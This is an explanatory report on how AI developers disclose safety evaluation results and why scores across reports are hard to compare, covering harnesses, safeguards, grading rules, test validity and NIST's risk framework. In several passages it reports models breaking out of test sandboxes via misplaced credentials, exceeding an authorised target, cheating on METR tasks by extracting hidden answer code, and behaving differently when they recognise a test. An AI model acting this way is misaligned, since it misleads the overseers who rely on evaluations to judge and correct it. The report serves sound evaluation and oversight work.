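# Standardised disclosure of AI safety evaluation results and their comparability

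## Safety evaluations and the reports that disclose them

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and the larger developers publish results when they release a model. They call these documents model cards, system cards or safety cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for such documents by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), calls them all model reports. There is no common rule for what a model report contains, so each developer chooses which tests to run, how to run them and how much detail to give. As a result, readers can seldom tell from two companies' reports whose model is safer. Under standardised disclosure, developers would report the same facts in the same form. Ideas for achieving this range from voluntary headings, such as those in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to disclosure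 laws.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or will do something harmful, or how well its safeguards hold. Capability and willingness are separate, since a model may be able to write working attack code but refuse every request for it. Developers disagree about what the term covers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) limits it to propensity, meaning whether the model did the right thing with a given input, and excludes tests of specific capabilities such as hacking skill. The broader definition suits disclosure better because release decisions depend on both capability and propensity. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers who find strong hacking or biology skills may make the public version decline certain tasks, and those who find that a model lies or takes actions it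 wasn't assigned may disclose the problem or postpone the release.

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures the share of 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities that a model finds again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. This gap of about 150 vulnerabilities reflects a difference between the models themselves only if both had the same tools, time, number of attempts and safeguard settings. Help Net Security gives the safeguard setting only for Opus.

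In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. CVE Rediscovery measures how many known flaws a model finds, so it supports a claim about finding known flaws. Other tests are needed to show whether the model would find unknown flaws at the same rate, or could turn any of them into a working attack.

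CVE Rediscovery is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run on many models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's "evals" similarly, as fixed tasks with defined criteria that it tracks across model generations. Benchmarks produce a number and anyone with the tasks can repeat them, so they are the obvious place to start standardising.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning as the usual methods. The term also covers experts probing what a model knows. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, specialists compared the model's scientific abilities with written sources and with human experts of varying ability.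 Red-teaming results are mostly judgements, and they depend on who the red-teamers were.

A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. In one of the trials for Mythos Preview, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. The measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic used the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, and the same model would presumably show less uplift against the tools of 2026.

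In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and acts over many steps. One example is Anthropic's sandbox test, which has more than 1,800 scenarios set inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. A fixed set of agent tasks with a scoring rule is also a benchmark, so these kinds of evaluation overlap.

The Mythos Preview card uses all four kinds. Anthropic writes there that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning it scores so near the top that the company learns little from them. Its decisions now rely less on these scores, which would be the easiest evidence to standardise, and more on noisier evidence, such as trends in performance over time and reports from staff who use the model.

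### The settings behind a score

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. Weak elicitation lowers scores on tests of dangerous capability, which favours the developer by making the model look safer than it is. For Mythos Preview's automated biology tests, Anthropic rewrote prompts after studying failures and reported the highest score across several versions of the model.

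The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. The same model in a better harness can complete more tasks.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, through training that teaches it to refuse and separate classifiers that block a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

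Pre-mitigation results come from a model with its safeguards removed or reduced, and indicate what an attacker might get after defeating them. Post-mitigation results come from a model with its safeguards in place, and indicate what an ordinary user encounters. Confusing the two can seriously mislead readers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of agent tests. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the result does not describe the product as sold. Removing safeguards also does not always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with mitigations sometimes do better than those without, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also damages ability.

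### From the two-page card to the long report

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The card was originally a record of one to two pages that would accompany every released machine-learning model. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The researchers worried mainly that models could make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and nobody had disclosed this beforehand, so the card was to report results for each group and for combinations of groups. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

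By February 2024, the format had spread widely enough for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) to draw on some 32,000 cards.

Its analysis found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Reports later expanded to cover whole systems, as companies built models into products with filters, tools and data sources around them. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper on system cards, credits Meta with formalising this wider document under the name "System-Level Transparency". According to the paper, the reasoning was that risk arises in the whole system and a card for the model alone misses much of it.

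The Mythos Preview card's table of contents lists sections up to page 245. About 90 pages assess alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The chapter on cybersecurity, the field whose risks led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release, is seven pages long, with more in a separate blog post. Page counts don't measure coverage, and most cards are very different from this one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for models whose weights anyone can download, with entries for the upstream models that influenced the new one, the safety training it received and its known failures.

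Mitchell and colleagues expected software developers to use the model card to design products, organisations to decide whether to adopt a model, policymakers to understand how a system might fail, and people affected by a model to seek remedies. Readers of a 2026 report make some more consequential decisions. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to attach and what to train next. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need the evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little. Outsiders use it to check the developer's conclusions. After the release of Mythos 5.2, for example, the blogger thezvi went through the card threshold by threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing with Anthropic on biological weapons but disputing its decision on automated AI research.

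### Comparability

Two results are comparable when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than to the testing methods. Readers want to make three kinds of comparison, some harder than others.

Customers and regulators most obviously need comparisons between developers, but these are the hardest to make, often because the developers have not published corresponding figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* compared recent documents and found that xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and safeguards, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections.

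Successive models from one developer are easier to compare, since the developer can keep its own test fixed. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier recent Claude models did, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic concedes this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall could be due to the model recognising the test. One OpenAI study is partly reassuring. It found that models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to do better in production, even though the rates in the two settings differed. If that holds elsewhere, a test can rank models correctly while giving the wrong level of risk. However, this is only one company's study, and a correct ranking is less useful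 to readers than an accurate level of risk.

Comparing different testers' results for the same model provides a check on the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that outside testing by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed with the company's own view of the model's ability to automate AI research. The check works only if both parties tested the same thing, which is in doubt for Mythos 5.2. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi cites this estimate against Anthropic's decision, but acknowledges that it refers to a different internal model and that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one released. His argument therefore depends on the models being close in ability. He thinks they are, but METR's estimate alone cannot settle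 the matter.

### Format, procedure and threshold

"Standard" can mean three things in this field. Rules about salt in packet soup illustrate all three. A format standard sets which facts a report must state and in what form, such as a rule that the maker must print the salt content per 100 grams. A procedure standard governs how to run and score the test, such as a rule for how a laboratory measures salt. A threshold standard determines which result counts as acceptable, such as a limit on how much salt a soup can contain and still be called "low salt".

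Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, drew partly on warning labels for food and toys when they designed its entry for out-of-scope uses. They complained that machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor standard formats for reporting the results.

If a format standard applied to CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic would have to state the number of vulnerabilities, the attempts allowed, the harness and the safeguards active for each model. Readers could then see whether the 89.6% and the 81.3% were measured under the same conditions. If they were not, readers would know that the two scores are not comparable, but would still lack scores that are. Producing those would require a procedure standard, under which every developer ran the test with the same tools and the same number of attempts. STREAM is a format standard. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can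 satisfy it even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", provided outsiders get enough information to notice the flaws.

A threshold standard would set the score at which some action is required. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, and any higher score calls for further testing. Such a threshold is only as reliable as the testing procedure, because a dangerous model can score below 60% if the developer elicits its capabilities poorly.

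In practice, thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, as stated in the Mythos 5.1 card, is whether the model can functionally replace rare expert talent. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model stayed below the threshold but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what number would have crossed it.

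## Why two published safety scores often cannot be compared

A tester makes at least eight choices that affect a safety score: which version of the model to run, which questions to ask, how to prompt the model, which harness and tools to give it, how much computation to allow, which safeguards to leave on, who or what grades the answers, and how to convert the grades into a score. Two developers who choose differently can publish different scores for equally dangerous models. A reader can tell that their choices differed only if both reports state them.

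Some of the best measurements of these effects come from two tests of general ability rather than safety: METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, the testers scored the same model in several ways and published every result. Tests of dangerous abilities use similar harnesses and scoring rules, so changing these would presumably affect their scores about as much.

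### Model version and question set

Developers test their models during training, so the scores in one report can belong to several versions of a model. OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes evaluations run on intermediate versions throughout training, followed by a final automated round on the versions the company planned to launch. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that the data in an earlier OpenAI report did not describe the o1 model that the company released.

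McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which version of a model produced each result and whether it matches the released one. They also ask developers who tested only an earlier version to estimate how much the two differ in ability. Earlier versions are often weaker, so omitting this information tends to make the released model look safer than it is.

The questions can change too, even when the benchmark keeps its name. ProtocolQA, from the research lab FutureHouse, is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Each question introduces a serious error into a published protocol, describes the result in the lab, and asks how to fix the procedure. For the o3 report, OpenAI took 108 of these questions and removed the answer options, so the model had to write a short answer. OpenAI did this to make the test harder and more realistic.

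OpenAI's change of format may well be an improvement, but it means that its ProtocolQA score cannot be compared with another developer's multiple-choice score. McCaslin and colleagues note that multiple-choice options can contain patterns that help a model pick the right answer, and that results in the two formats may correlate poorly. There is therefore no reliable way to convert one score into the other.

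The comparison with people also depends on the test. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. All the o3 and o4-mini models fell short of the consensus, and all but one fell short of the median. The same report includes a second troubleshooting test, with 350 multiple-choice questions about virology. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% on that test. Readers who saw only one of these results would reach opposite conclusions about whether the models had overtaken people at troubleshooting, depending on which one they saw. The two tests differ in subject as well as format, so format alone may not explain the contrast.

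Readers can see such differences only if a report gives the number of questions, how the testers selected them, the answer format and any change from the published benchmark. OpenAI, for example, stated its change to ProtocolQA. Readers also need the number of questions to judge how much of a gap between two scores could be sampling error.

### Prompts, harness and computation

Another test in the o3 report shows how much the instructions can matter. OpenAI built an imitation of a small online retailer's computer network and asked models to break in and steal data. No model succeeded when given only the goal and a login key, or when also given a rough plan of the attack. When OpenAI supplied part of the code for the solution, o3 and o4-mini completed the attack fairly reliably. One could fairly conclude from different runs that these models can or cannot carry out the attack, so readers need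 to know how much help the models had.

A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee equal elicitation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, and found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. They solved this by picking the best set of up to five questions for each model separately. A report should therefore state both the prompts and how the testers arrived at them.

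The harness can have an even larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can keep working without losing track of what came before.

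OpenAI had been arguing for these settings since July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it tried to explain why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

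OpenAI recommends these settings to anyone comparing models because it says they match real use in its products. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparisons because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and it now publishes both results with labels. Both positions are reasonable because the scores serve different purposes. The higher score is probably more useful to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker would also use the provider's features. Someone ranking developers needs the common harness, although it can still disadvantage a model that relies heavily on features the harness lacks.

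Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread in the press, including in TNW, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The improvement is still very large, but it is about 55 percentage points rather than 92.

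ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on thinking before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
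| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

Astra's score with the Standard harness ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting, but the setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. A reader therefore needs to know the harness to correct for a difference in computation. Reporting the cost of a run doesn't replace stating the setting, because the Standard run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored far lower.

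Allowing repeated attempts is another way to use more computation. OpenAI tested o3 on hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. By this measure, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so one developer could report 93% and another, counting single attempts, could report 20% for the same ability.

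Tools can also affect scores. Access to the internet raised o3's score by 7% on one set of biology questions but did not change o4-mini's. A model that can browse may also find the answers online, so OpenAI reported only results without browsing for the hacking challenges. Readers can notice these differences only if a report describes the harness, lists the tools, and states the reasoning setting, the limits on time and text, and the number of attempts.

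### Safeguards on or off

For the o3 report, OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests, alongside the versions it planned to launch. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% in every category. The launch versions refused every question about operational planning. A developer that published only the launch versions' results would appear to have a much safer model than one that published only the helpful-only results.

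In 2025, this was a realistic worry. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what six developers had disclosed about models of the time:

- OpenAI gave both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1.
- Anthropic gave pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, using "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define, and no post-mitigation results.
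- Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5.
- Alibaba gave basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5.
- Meta wrote that it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, with little further detail.
- DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

A reader who put Anthropic's results beside Google's would have been comparing a model with reduced safeguards to one with its safeguards in place.

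Bowen and colleagues also showed why one kind of result is not enough. They first tested four models on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. o1 looks as worrying as GPT-4o if only accuracy is reported, but similar to Claude and Gemini if only compliance is. Readers need both results to see that GPT-4o was the only model that scored high and also complied often. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a stand-in for a true pre-mitigation test. They present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a formal evaluation.

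These models are long out of date, but unclear safeguard settings are still a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these results gives the safeguard setting only for Sol. If Astra also ran without production safeguards, the model itself has improved a great deal. If Astra had them, some or all of the improvement could come from the safeguards.

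McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which safeguards were active in each test, whether and how hard the testers tried to get around them, and how many questions the model refused.

### Graders and scoring rules

Two grading methods can produce different results from the same answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests, first in their original form and then with four kinds of added framing, such as a statement that a grader would assess the response. This made 140 comparisons between a framed and an unframed version. The researchers found that the framing had a statistically significant effect in one comparison when they graded the answers by searching for keywords, and in 21 when a language model graded them.

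The models' compliance rate on the original requests was about 18% under both graders. On the requests that mentioned a grader, it was 17.4% under the keyword search and 13.2% under the language model. Keyword searches are crude, so the language model is more likely to be right, but language models also have biases. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably.

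This matters in practice because developers often use their own models as graders. OpenAI used a version of o1-preview to grade o3's answers about biological threats, though it checked the grades against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the marking instructions. A 2026 critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's alignment assessment are largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A report should therefore name the grading model and include its instructions and how closely it agreed with human experts. If people graded the answers, the report should state how many there were, what qualifications they had, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they disagreed.

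The scoring rule can change the result even when everyone agrees on what the model did. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

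METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

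The choice also affects how Sol ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. None of the rules is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its coding ability. But counting it as a failure could understate that ability, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

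METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers with the same scoring rule could still get different results. Testers need to define cheating, report how often it happened and explain how they scored it. Publishing the result under each scoring rule, as METR did, is better still.

Refusals create the same problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if the tester discards them and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes for GPT-6 Astra, to get a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. That is sensible for a developer trying not to underestimate danger, but a model can then appear more capable because it refuses more, and a competitor that counted refusals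 as failures would get a lower score for the same behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, which quotes OpenAI's explanation, suggests that the few large increases in Astra's scores are likely artefacts of counting refusals as successes.

### Comparable scores can still mislead

If two developers made all eight choices identically, their scores would be comparable, but both could still be misleading, because the test might not measure what it is supposed to measure.

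*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. Its example is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, even if every model took the exam under identical conditions.

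A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness", which people define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers articles up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so these percentages do not measure how common the faults are in the safety tests of 2026.

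ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find an error in a written protocol. The safety concern is that a model could help someone do dangerous work in a real laboratory, which also takes manual skill, equipment and materials. If written troubleshooting poorly predicts success in the laboratory, even comparable ProtocolQA scores will misrepresent the danger in the same way.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores from different tests of the same ability should converge, and that the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others. In the o3 report, the models scored above the human baseline on one troubleshooting test and below its human baseline on the other, which at least suggests that "laboratory troubleshooting" isn't one simple quantity.

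Validity also suffers if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Frontier models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. The experiment measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question on their own or whether they act on the answer.

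The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. In an experiment by Nayan and colleagues, telling models that a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one case. The wording clearly matters, but a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer, and one that seems hypothetical could make it look more dangerous.

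Other researchers have intervened more directly by adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often models took covert actions in one 2025 study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in a 2026 study.

Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. The experiment does not distinguish between two possibilities that Anthropic raises. The model may be more likely to assist misuse in deployment than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, which would also protect against misuse in deployment.

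Reports on evaluation awareness usually state how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The tests and the models were different, so the gap is weak evidence of which models suspect tests more often. A model can also recognise a test without writing it down, so these rates are a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

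Even one developer's measures can give conflicting results. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being tested than recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

If one model recognises a test more often than another, the same test may show the first model behaving better than usual and the second behaving normally. Readers therefore need to know how often each model recognised the test, how this was measured and, ideally, what the results were when recognition was suppressed. OpenAI partly addressed this on 9 September, six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by adding that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model recognises a test too often for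 the test to be useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

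## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a structure for disclosure

Even a full account of a test's settings leaves out why the developer chose that test, how much risk it was prepared to accept and what it did about the result. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has headings for all of these. NIST wrote it to help any organisation that builds or uses AI manage the risks, not as a template for model reports, and disclosure is a small part of it. But the headings are public and apply to every kind of AI system, and several later attempts at a reporting form build on them.

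### Functions, categories and subcategories

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it in January 2023, after three workshops and public comment on two drafts. The framework is voluntary, and organisations in any sector can use it for any application.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Most safety scores cover only part of this. A refusal rate, for example, measures how often a model turns down harmful requests in a test, but not how many people will make such requests or how much damage an answer would do.

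The framework's Core consists of four functions. Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, who is responsible for what, and how it deals with suppliers. Map covers the context of a particular system, such as its purpose, its users and the harm it could do. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers decisions about the risks the organisation has found, including whether to release the system.

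NIST (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into numbered subcategories. Measure 2, for example, covers evaluating whether a system is trustworthy, and its subcategory Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. Measure alone has 22 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two. NIST suggests ways to achieve these outcomes in a separate online Playbook.

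Organisations can apply the functions in any order and pick the subcategories that suit them. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". This flexibility makes the framework usable for a small company with few staff, but readers learn little from a developer's claim to follow the AI RMF, because two developers can honestly make that claim after covering different subcategories.

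Most of the subcategories about testing concern keeping records rather than publishing them. A developer can document its test sets in an internal file, as Measure 2.1 recommends, without publishing it. NIST lists transparency as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, but it also tells organisations to consider the resources transparency requires and the need to protect proprietary information. A developer that wants to use the AI RMF for disclosure therefore also has to publish these records.

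### The subcategories that bear on disclosure

Thirteen subcategories are particularly useful for explaining a safety result:

| Subcategory | What the organisation establishes or records |
|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | The system's intended purpose, users and setting, with its possible benefits and harms |
| Map 1.5 | How much risk the organisation will tolerate |
| Map 2.3 | Issues of test design, including whether the test measures what it should |
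| Map 5.1 | How likely and how large each impact is |
| Measure 1.1 | The chosen metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and any risks it will not or cannot measure |
| Measure 1.3 | Regular assessment by independent assessors, or by internal experts who were not front-line developers |
| Measure 2.1 | Test sets, metrics and details of the testing tools |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to real use |
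| Measure 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and the limits on generalising from it |
| Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance |
| Manage 1.1 | Whether the system achieves its purpose, and whether development or release should go ahead |
| Manage 1.4 | The risks that remain for customers and users |
| Govern 4.2 | The system's risks and potential impacts, which the organisation also communicates more broadly |

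Readers of model reports often cannot tell why a test is missing. If a report contains no test of long conversations, for example, the developer may never have run one, may have run one and left it out, or may have thought the risk too small to test. Measure 1.1 deals with this problem because a developer that publishes its answer has to name the risks it did not measure.

Other subcategories are less strict than they first appear. Measure 1.3 allows an organisation to use its own staff for assessments instead of outsiders, provided they did not do the front-line development. Measure 2.1 covers test sets, metrics and tools, but no subcategory in Measure mentions elicitation, the number of attempts, the amount of computation or whether the safeguards were on. A conscientious developer would include these details under Measure 2.1, but another could write only "internal test set, automated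 grading".

### One refusal claim under the four functions

Suppose a developer called Alder announces that its new model refuses 98% of harmful requests. Readers can't tell from this claim alone which requests Alder used, who sent them or what happened to the other 2%.

Under Map, Alder first states the intended use, which is a chat assistant for the general public, in English, without access to tools (Map 1.1). Alder thinks the most likely harm is help with fraud, and the most severe is help with weapons (Map 5.1). It will tolerate answers to at most 3% of harmful requests overall, and to none about weapons (Map 1.5). Readers can now compare the 98% with a minimum of 97%. The timing of that limit also matters, because organisations can apply the functions in any order, and the AI RMF does not prevent a developer from testing first and then choosing a tolerance that the model has already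 met.

Under Measure, Alder explains that it counted how many requests the model refused on a single attempt and did not test other languages, long conversations or users who keep trying to get around a refusal (Measure 1.1). Its staff wrote 1,000 requests, 100 in each of ten categories. They sent each request once to the version planned for release, with the safeguards on, and a language model graded the answers (Measure 2.1). Colleagues from another team checked a sample of the grades, but no outsider did (Measure 1.3). Alder warns that the result may not hold for requests unlike those its staff wrote (Measure 2.5).

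The model answered 20 of the 1,000 requests, and 14 of these were about fraud. It therefore refused only 86% of the fraud requests, far below the headline figure. It refused all 100 requests about weapons, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so the test cannot show that Alder has met its tolerance of zero.

NIST wants organisations to report measures of uncertainty with their test results. Alder's overall measured failure rate of 2% is within the tolerance of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, which extends just beyond the tolerance. Measure 2.6 requires the remaining risk to be within the tolerance, without specifying whether to use the measured rate or the top of the interval. Alder uses the measured rate, though a more cautious developer might use the top of the interval.

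Under Manage, Alder decides to release the model after adding a filter for fraud requests (Manage 1.1). It discloses that it has not repeated the test with the filter, so the 98% applies to a slightly different product from the one on sale. It also describes the remaining risk to users and the public (Manage 1.4). If people send a million such requests a month and the failure rate matches the test's, the model will answer 20,000 of them.

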